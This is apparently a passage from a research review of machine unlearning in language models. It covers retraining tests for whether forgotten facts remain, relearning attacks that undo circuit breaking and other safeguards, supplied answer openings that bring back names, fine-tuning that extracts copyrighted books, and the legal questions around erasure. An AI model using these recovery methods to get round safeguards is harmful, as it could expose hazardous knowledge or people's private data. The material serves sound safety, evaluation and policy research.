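An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining brought the information back. Its list of birthdays accidentally included a few names more than once, with different dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

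Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially, so further training can easily undo it. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts just before unlearning them, such as those using TOFU's fictitious authors, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training. But unlearning doesn't always remove recently taught facts. Xiang and colleagues taught their models the TOFU biographies this way, and steering restored at least half of what the models had stopped saying.

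Stronger unlearning did not prevent retraining from recovering the facts. At one setting, RMU reduced accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. A model can therefore lose much of its usefulness and still retain the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, even though the facts had to remain in the unchanged first half. Retraining raised it to 83%, about the same as the model's score on the birthdays it had been trained to keep (82%). The test can therefore detect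 retained knowledge even when a model has learned to withhold only some people's birthdays.

The retraining test might still fail if a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on one fact would not help recover the others. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and found similar recovery. Each method reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to 0%. Retraining on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the rest to over 60% in the worst case. The two groups of facts did not overlap, although a model can still sometimes infer one fact from another.

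### Reviving the form of an answer

Retraining can revive forgotten answers even when the new text contains none of them. Researchers call this benign relearning. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark attributed it to shared topics, so text about Harry Potter would revive facts about Harry Potter better than unrelated text would. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR had given some texts more training steps than others. When they gave each text the same number of steps and recorded its best result, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, revived Harry Potter answers about as well as a text about Harry Potter.

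They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. To test this, they had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and asked for each author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. They then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as their genre. The other asked for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember. To measure how closely two sentences matched in form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

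similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The name questions about other authors averaged 0.45 on this measure against the forgotten questions, and the other questions about the forgotten authors averaged 0.23. The table shows how often the model then gave a forgotten name exactly.

| Retraining steps | After other questions about the forgotten authors | After name questions about other authors |
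|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Retraining on questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, even though those questions often included the authors' names. The name questions about other authors contained none of the forgotten names, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model itself. A control model that had never learned about the ten authors stayed at 0% after retraining on either set. With so few authors, one or two more or fewer names would change the percentages considerably, but not the contrast between the columns.

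A second experiment required no retraining. Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of its old answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City ... is". The model then completed the sentence with the right name in about 90% of cases.

Training can suppress a whole answer by making only its beginning unlikely, and the researchers' measurements suggest that this happened here. During unlearning, the loss on the opening words rose faster than the loss on the names. This is probably because the answers about all ten authors open with similar words, so every example makes those words less likely, while only one author's examples make any particular name less likely. Retraining on other authors' names makes the opening likely again, and the forgotten name can then follow, even if the model's associations with Kuwait City have not changed.

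So for most of these names, training had suppressed a way of answering more than the fact itself. This may also explain why rewording a question rarely brought answers back in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. A reworded question does not supply the opening of the answer, which is the part the model has learned to avoid.

The pattern also appeared with knowledge from a model's original training. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had Llama-2-7B unlearn trivia about Harry Potter and then retrained it on similar questions about other characters, such as Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes. Its answers about Harry Potter improved greatly, sometimes to the original level or above. Retraining on a text about Harry that contained the answers to five of the ten test questions had little effect. GPT-4o scored how well each response answered the question, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater tendency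 to give full replies. The experiment with TOFU avoids this problem because only the exact name counted as correct.

If repeated wording is the cause, varying it should help. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to be forgotten in many forms before unlearning, which reduced their similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. When given the opening of the answer, the model then produced the right name in 30% of cases after 25 steps of unlearning and in none later on. After 50 steps, retraining did not bring the names back either. The model also did better on the authors it was supposed to remember, probably because it needed fewer steps to forget the others.

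On these tests, the model now matched the control. Deeb and Roger had also used several wordings of each birthday during unlearning, which may be one reason the birthdays were hard to recover. It can't be the whole explanation, since they did the same with the historical dates, and those were recovered.

Models trained to say "I don't know", either by simple refusal training or by the preference method DPO, stopped giving the names sooner than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. But their training was the easiest to reverse. Retraining them on name questions about other authors restored nearly all the names within a few steps.

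### Learning fast for other reasons

A model can relearn something quickly without having kept it. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), researchers trained several networks to recognise handwritten digits without any examples of the digit 3, then refitted only the last layer on all ten digits. These networks recognised 95.3% of new 3s, compared with 97.5% for networks that had seen 3s from the start. The features they had learned for other digits were evidently good enough to pick out a 3.

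Networks unlearned by a method called NegGrad+ reached 96.8% after the same refitting, but that score alone doesn't show that they kept their knowledge of 3s. Subtracting the control gives a recovered fraction of 0.68, which also means little because the original and control networks differed by only 2.2 points, and the control's score varied by about 2 points between training runs. The recovered fraction is informative only when the original model clearly outperforms the control.

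Someone who once learned German might relearn it quickly because they remember some of it, or because learning any second language early makes the next one easier. Choi and colleagues compared Korean adoptees with Dutch people who had no early exposure to Korean, but not with people adopted from a third country. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made the equivalent of that missing comparison with speech-recognition models. They trained models on German and then switched abruptly to French, to imitate adoption. After 4,000 steps of French, the models' accuracy in German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as their accuracy on shuffled audio (25.4%).

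When later retrained on German, these models reached a set level of accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. If the French-only models took 1,000 steps, the models that began with German would take 857 and those that began with English about 983. Starting with English would save about 17 steps and starting with German 143, so most of the advantage came from having learned German in particular.

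That advantage shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues replaced the models' earliest layers with layers from the French-only models. These early layers process sound before it takes the form of consonants and vowels. Like the adoptees who learned Korean consonants quickly but recognised no Korean words, the models had kept something that helped with the sounds, but this doesn't amount to knowing German.

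*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes the retraining test for a wider audience, and one reader raised a related objection about removing whole subjects. The reader imagined using a magic scalpel to cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole shaped like Harry Potter, which a little retraining on the subject would fill. Roger replied that if retraining could fill the hole so easily, someone trying to misuse the model might do the same.

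By Deeb and Roger's definition, a model has not lost information if the gap left by unlearning reveals what was removed. But facts about Harry Potter also depend on one another, so a capable model might infer some of them from the retraining text alone. A control model that was not trained on the books would show how many facts can be inferred this way, and any advantage the unlearned model had over it would have to come from what unlearning left behind. Inference is hardly a problem with random birthdays, because general knowledge can't reveal when an invented person was born.

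### Methods built to withstand retraining

Since 2024, researchers have designed unlearning methods with the retraining test in mind. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first asked why the older methods are so easy to reverse. They ranked the directions in which a model's activations vary across the forget set, from most variable to least. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the most variable directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Unlearning changed the activations little along the less variable directions, but retraining reversed a smaller share of those changes.

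Their approximate theory of retraining gives

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × t)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The most variable directions represent what many examples have in common, so retraining on some facts pushes the activations for the others the same way. This resembles the finding about opening words, which are also common to many answers.

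The remedy is to unlearn along the less variable directions. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) filter the dominant directions out of each training update. Xiao and colleagues' minor component unlearning (MCU) removes those directions before calculating the loss. They applied both methods to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to produce output unrelated to their previous output. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on historical dates and on WMDP's biology questions.

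| Model | Dates, unlearned | Dates, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

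The original model scored 68.4% on the dates and 64.0% on the biology questions. RMU alone is still about as reversible on the dates as it was in 2024, but the best combinations leave little to recover. MLP Breaking with both additions also kept most of the model's general knowledge, as its MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 63.8 after it unlearned the dates. No method in Deeb and Roger's earlier paper came close to these results on facts from the original training.

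How close these models are to erasure depends on what a never-trained model would score on the dates. If it would score 25%, the recovered fractions for the two best combinations are 0.14 and 0.20. If it would score 31.2%, as the control did on the birthdays, they are about 0 and 0.07. The true control score might be higher still, since a model that knows roughly when an event happened can rule out some of the years.

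Another difficulty is that the researchers designed MCU to make changes that retraining does not easily reverse. A low score after retraining could therefore mean that MCU destroyed the facts or that it suppressed them in a way this kind of retraining can't undo. The researchers' formula predicts that enough retraining would gradually reverse the changes, though they also argue that the necessary signals would tend to cancel out. Steering or probing the same models would be a useful check, because neither relies on retraining.

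*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports progress on TOFU, but it includes a control model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Its method slowed relearning compared with gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but the model still relearned faster than the control. The researchers retrained the models on the forgotten facts themselves, so only the speed of relearning indicates what they had kept.

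### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Another approach is to abandon the old weights and distill the model into a new network. In distillation, a developer trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether matching the outputs of a model never trained on some material is enough to erase that material. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the control on both English and Korean text, until the difference between them almost disappeared.

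The bilingual model's outputs were now practically indistinguishable from those of the control, which had never been trained on Korean. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the control, learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from the weights it had kept. If distance between models were measured only by their outputs, the bilingual model would meet the standard for unlearning that Yoon, Jun and No propose, even though it had kept something of Korean. The researchers measured how well the models predicted Korean text, so the result doesn't establish how much Korean the bilingual model still understood.

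A developer who wants to remove a language usually doesn't have a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned Korean in the bilingual model by ordinary methods and distilled the result into a new network. The new network behaved much like the unlearned model but relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the control. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

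The student can learn only from the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has stopped expressing Korean, those outputs contain little Korean to copy, however much remains in its weights. The original unlearning therefore has to be thorough. The arithmetic model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems after RMU, compared with 1.3% after a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible. Distillation also helped less after RMU.

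Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and then repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. It then learns to imitate the undamaged teacher. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but repairing the model took more training. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained only on the permitted data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

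These results come from small models built for the purpose. For the WMDP benchmark, Lee and colleagues applied the method to an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, and damaged it much less. The method again made relearning harder, but MMLU scores fell by nearly five points on average, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training data. Whether a developer with more resources could fully repair a large model is an open question.

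### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct way to make a model that lacks some knowledge is never to train it on that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The strictest version of their automatic filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

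Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

For comparison, the researchers treated an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations on hazardous text to point away from their original direction. Circuit breaking reduced scores on the multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did. The researchers then retrained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off. Articles on unrelated subjects could hardly have taught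 the model hazardous biology, so circuit breaking had suppressed much of that knowledge but left it in the weights.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards. Retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text can teach a model a lot it never knew, so improvement in a filtered model would not be evidence of leftover knowledge. The filtered models approximate models never trained on the subject, so the gap between them and a suppressed model after the same retraining indicates how much the suppressed model had kept.

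Filters inevitably miss some documents, and a larger model might work out more of the missing facts from general biology. Roger raises this concern and adds that developers can't rely on experiments with smaller models to predict whether a filter will be good enough. Filtering also can't address a request that arrives after training, such as a complaint from someone whose private details the model has learned.

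Filtering also doesn't stop a model from understanding the subject when it reads about it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and they asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still find the answer in a passage on biology. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. Filtering had already kept most of the subject out of their training, so circuit breaking must have impaired their ability to use information in the prompt.

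## Released models and what an unlearning claim can assert

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the model had learned, often because they had taught it the facts themselves. People who study a released model rarely know this. The developer may have trained it to avoid a subject, left the subject out of its training data, or done some of each. Developers seldom publish enough to show which.

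### Political facts in Chinese models

Several Chinese companies release the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. When users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the Falun Gong religious movement or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or give false answers. Occasionally they answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) took the correct answers as a sign that the models contain knowledge that their answers usually leave out, and tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

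Another model wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects. The final test used 90 of them, chosen from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied more than 1,500 relevant facts, which a third model checked. Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as mentioned if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

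The smaller Qwen model mentioned 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honest answers, none about the censored subjects, it mentioned 73%. Those examples could not have taught it what happened in Xinjiang, so the additional facts must already have been in its weights. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the effect came from weakening the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated the false answers.

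Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise a falsehood. They showed each model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. The models' verdicts were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1-mini. But when the smaller model was asked directly whether its last answer had contained anything inaccurate, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. As with the models that would not confirm their secret word, the wording of a recognition test can hide what a model can judge.

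There was no version of these models trained without text about the subjects to use for comparison. This weakens the recognition result, because untruthful answers might have an evasive or official tone that a model could detect without having learned the facts. The rise from 26% to 73% is harder to explain without stored knowledge. But the remaining 27% could be facts that the model never learned, that it learned but still does not state, or that happened not to come up in ten answers.

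The figures also don't measure how much such models withhold in general, because the researchers preferred questions that sometimes drew a truthful answer to questions that the models always refused. The figures don't identify the stage of training responsible either, since a model trained on many official accounts might repeat them by default, even if nobody had penalised it for saying otherwise. The pattern of refusals makes deliberate suppression likely, but the experiment establishes only that the models have latent knowledge.

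### Books that return after fine-tuning

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested that position in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, using 81 books still under copyright. They gave GPT-4o a summary of what happens in a passage and asked it to write the passage. It wrote suitable prose but never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of the original.

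They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into the real text, using some books for training and others for testing. Models trained only on the novels of Haruki Murakami went on to reproduce passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, in one case over 460 words without a break. To measure how much of a book came back, the researchers made 100 attempts at each passage and computed

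coverage = words of the book inside a matching run of five or more words ÷ all words in the book

after discarding phrases that the summary had already supplied. Average coverage was 7.4% for the original GPT-4o and 48.5% for the fine-tuned models on authors they had not been trained on. For a few books it reached 85% to 90%.

In the tests on unrelated authors, about 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which is roughly 3% of the average book. The share in long runs was much higher for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. A control model that never trained on the text matters less here than in a multiple-choice test, because no model would guess 460 consecutive words of a novel.

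It is less certain why the models did not produce this text before fine-tuning. The best evidence comes from Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released versions from before and after the training that made it an assistant. The earlier version reached 92% coverage. The assistant covered between 10.5% and 24.5% of the tested books, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. So the assistant training had hidden much of the text without removing it. But that training taught the model many things at once, and learning to converse might reduce recitation even without a penalty for reciting.

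Liu and colleagues also varied the training text and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, restored about as much of the book as training on Murakami's, while machine-written stories restored very little. They conclude that training on text from the model's earlier training restores access to other stored text. The comparison shows that practice at the task is not enough, and their explanation is plausible, but the machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style, which might account for some of the gap.

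Outsiders also don't know the source of the book text the models were trained on. All but one of the 81 books appear in two well-known pirated collections. About 90% of the recovered passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two huge collections of web text, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. Most of the long passages were therefore somewhere on the web, so the evidence that the models were trained on pirated copies remains circumstantial.

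### Five claims and their evidence

A developer who announces that a model has unlearned something could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not say it when asked | Many sampled answers to ordinary questions | Another wording brings it back |
| It does not say it under varied prompts and languages | Indirect questions, supplied openings, other languages and scripts | The model recognises the fact or acts on it |
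| It cannot recognise it | The never-trained control's score on a test that the original model passes | The activations still carry it |
| Nobody can read it from the activations | Probes that find no more than the same kind of probe finds in the control | A different probe would find it |
| It returns no faster than in the control | Retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others, with the control treated alike | Another kind of retraining would bring it back |

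The first claim was true of GPT-4o for nearly all the text of the 81 books, but fine-tuning showed that the fifth would have been false. Even the first claim was often false of the smaller Qwen model, because it sometimes answered truthfully without any help.

From one row to the next, the evidence takes more work to gather and the claims mostly become stronger. The order isn't strict, because the first two claims concern the model's outputs and the last three compare the model with a control. If the control can infer a fact, a model may still output that fact after every trace of it has been removed.

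### One person's request

Suppose a woman in Vienna asks a developer to remove her personal data from a chatbot. The model has learned her street, her former employer and the size of her debts from an old insolvency notice on the web.

The developer trains the model to stop giving these details, then asks about her 300 times and gets no disclosure. This is decent but limited evidence for the first claim. If the model disclosed something in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing no disclosure in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can say that the rate is probably below 1%, but even a rate that low might expose her details if all her neighbours use the chatbot.

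To test the second claim, the developer asks who on that street went bankrupt, gives the model the first half of a sentence from the notice, and repeats the questions in other languages. The developer should also write her name in other scripts, since translated names and questions have brought back answers that unlearning in one language seemed to have removed.

The third claim is hard to test because there are too few questions to ask. With her three details and two more from the notice, the developer could write five questions with four options each. Random answers would include at least two correct ones 37% of the time. A fairer plan is to handle requests in batches and test the method across the whole batch as well as on each person. Two hundred people with five questions each would give 1,000 questions, enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points.

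Instead of using a retrained model as the control, the developer could ask the same questions about invented people with equally plausible streets and employers. If the model picks out the true details of the removed people no more often than the details designated as correct for the invented ones, it probably can no longer recognise them. The two sets must be equally easy to guess, as with the old and new words in studies of forgotten languages.

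The developer tests the remaining two claims on the same batch. It trains a probe on the details of half the people and tests it on the other half, which includes the woman in Vienna. The developer then retrains a copy of the model on the first half and checks whether her details return. A higher score than for the invented people would mean that the weights had kept some of the information.

A model that passed all these tests could still reveal sensitive information about the person whose data was removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes a model that has never seen a person's records but has learned from those of many similar people. If a user supplies her age, address and other details, the model may infer something sensitive about her health, perhaps correctly. A control model trained without her data would do the same, so removing her data would not prevent the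 inference, and the developer would have to suppress the answer.

The paper also discusses which items a removal should cover. A request to take someone's pictures out of the training data, for example, might or might not cover family photographs or pictures in which they appear in the background. For the woman in Vienna, the developer would have to decide whether to include a cousin's blog that mentions the bankruptcy without naming her. A claim of removal means little unless the developer specifies what they looked for.

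### What data protection law asks

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data if, for example, they have withdrawn their consent or the organisation used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The organisation must normally respond within a month, which is not long enough to retrain a large model.

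The article does not mention trained models, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that lawyers still dispute how it applies to them. If a model contains no personal data, there is nothing in it to erase. At the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered whether models contain such data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that consisting of numbers does not automatically make a model anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never meant the model to provide it.

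A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that they could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The standard does not require proof that no trace remains, but it applies to every person in the training data, so removing one person's details would not make the model anonymous.

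Several parts of the opinion are relevant to the choice between suppression and removal. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. It observes that measures affecting outputs may lower the risk from queries while doing nothing about direct extraction. It also allows for different levels of testing, because a public model is exposed to more people and more methods of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. The developer has to document all this, and if a regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

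The opinion mentions unlearning only briefly, in a list of extra safeguards that might help a developer justify its use of personal data. The list includes output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. The opinion does not decide whether either would satisfy a request under Article 17. For the woman in Vienna, evidence for the first two claims would address the risk from queries. If strangers can download the model, the EDPB's reasoning suggests that the last two claims would need evidence as well.

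### Songs, photographs and the contents of a model

Copyright law raises a similar question, because an unauthorised copy can infringe even if hardly anyone sees it. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over its models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the words of a chorus were, and the chatbot gave recognisable versions of the lyrics.

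OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and submitted as an example a 13-part riddle whose one-word answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI had needed a long series of clues to individual words to obtain two lines of each chorus, while GEMA had asked for the songs by title. The dispute resembles the one about steering and transplanted features, over whether the missing answer came from the model or from the test.

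In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held that the lyrics were too long and complex for coincidence to explain the match, and that the models contained reproductions of them. Under German law, a physical fixation of a work is a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical help. The court compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form. It said that GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

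LG München I added that a copy exists even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. On that reasoning, an output filter would not end the infringement inside the model, and the court prohibited reproduction in the model separately from reproduction in the chatbot's answers. But it did not have to rule on a model that had stopped reciting the songs. GEMA's proof depended on the chatbot's answers to simple questions. If recitation were well suppressed, a rights holder would need evidence more like that from the fine-tuning experiments.

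The London case, Getty Images v Stability AI, concerned photographs and an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. It went on to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. As the law firm Mills & Reeve explains, the High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it stored an actual copy of the work. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's finding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy".

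The two courts considered different kinds of model on different evidence, so both rulings could be right. Their tests also seem to differ. The Munich court found it enough that the model could generate the lyrics in recognisable form from learned probabilities. Under the London ruling, as Mills & Reeve describe it, a model might produce images nearly identical to its training images without storing them. Liu and colleagues think evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the London result.

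Neither ruling is final. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal that December, and that Getty argues an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The law firm Hogan Lovells still listed that appeal as pending in May 2026 (*Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*) and the German one as pending in September (*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). LG München I (2026) ordered another defendant not to copy five pieces of music and part of a sixth to train a music generator, even if the copying took place in the United States. Changing a finished model cannot satisfy such an order, because the order concerns what the developer did before the model existed.

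### Guarded services and open weights

Some people think suppression can be enough if the public can reach a model only through the company's own service, because a disclosure can then harm someone only through an answer, and the company can block answers. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice lends this some support. Google had to stop showing certain links in the European versions of its search engine when someone searched for a person's name. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. The court asked for measures that would prevent access or at least "seriously discourage" it, a standard that an imperfect filter might meet.

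The comparison with search is imperfect because a chatbot that has learned an insolvency notice can state its contents itself, even after the publisher has taken the page down. A search engine points to pages that other people publish, and those pages may be lawful.

American copyright cases offer a closer parallel. Liu and colleagues recall that authors sued Google and a university library consortium for scanning entire books. The courts allowed both to keep the scans, in part because users could not access the full text and the security looked sound. This reasoning can justify keeping a complete copy, but it depends on a good barrier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through services that the companies themselves offered to customers, and a model that customers can retrain is less guarded than one they can only question.

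Google's barrier partly held. The fine-tuned Gemini often returned an empty answer with a code identifying the book it had been about to recite. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of the books to recognise them. It might keep only digital fingerprints, but any filter needs some information about what it is meant to block. For the woman in Vienna, this could mean that the company holds a list of the details she wanted erased.

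Another argument for suppression is that removal may not prevent the output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training set includes people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. A developer worried about such drawings would need a filter no matter how carefully it chose the data.

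Those who insist on removal answer that some complaints are not about outputs. If a company used someone's data without a valid legal basis, that person may object to the company having the data at all. The same paper accepts that suppression might be irrelevant to a complaint about consent. It adds that a method that can't guarantee removal is unlikely to satisfy a law that explicitly requires the removal of training data.

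The case for removing knowledge from a model is strongest when a developer releases the weights. A filter on the company's servers doesn't protect downloaded copies, and anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. The Qwen model produced most of the tested facts after training on data that never mentioned them, and laboratory retraining has reversed many unlearning methods just as readily. The developer also can't recall the copies if someone later finds a way to recover the knowledge.

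The law may also treat the two kinds of release differently. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that if Getty wins its appeal, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion would have entered the United Kingdom. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. The Munich court's reasoning protects a hosted service less, because the copy in the weights counts wherever the court has jurisdiction over it. OpenAI provided its models from several places in Europe, including one in Germany.

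It seems reasonable for the amount a developer has to prove to depend on how people can access its model, as it does when the EDPB distinguishes public models from internal ones. A company that offers only a chatbot can promise the woman in Vienna that the chatbot will not disclose her details, if it has evidence for the first two claims. It should call this blocking, since it has no evidence of deletion. If it also sells fine-tuning, it has to test whether fine-tuning brings the details back. Before publishing the weights, it would need evidence for all five claims, and current methods may not be able to provide that for a model of that size. In that case, the developer can leave her details out of the next model it trains, but it cannot truthfully tell her that they have been deleted from the current one.
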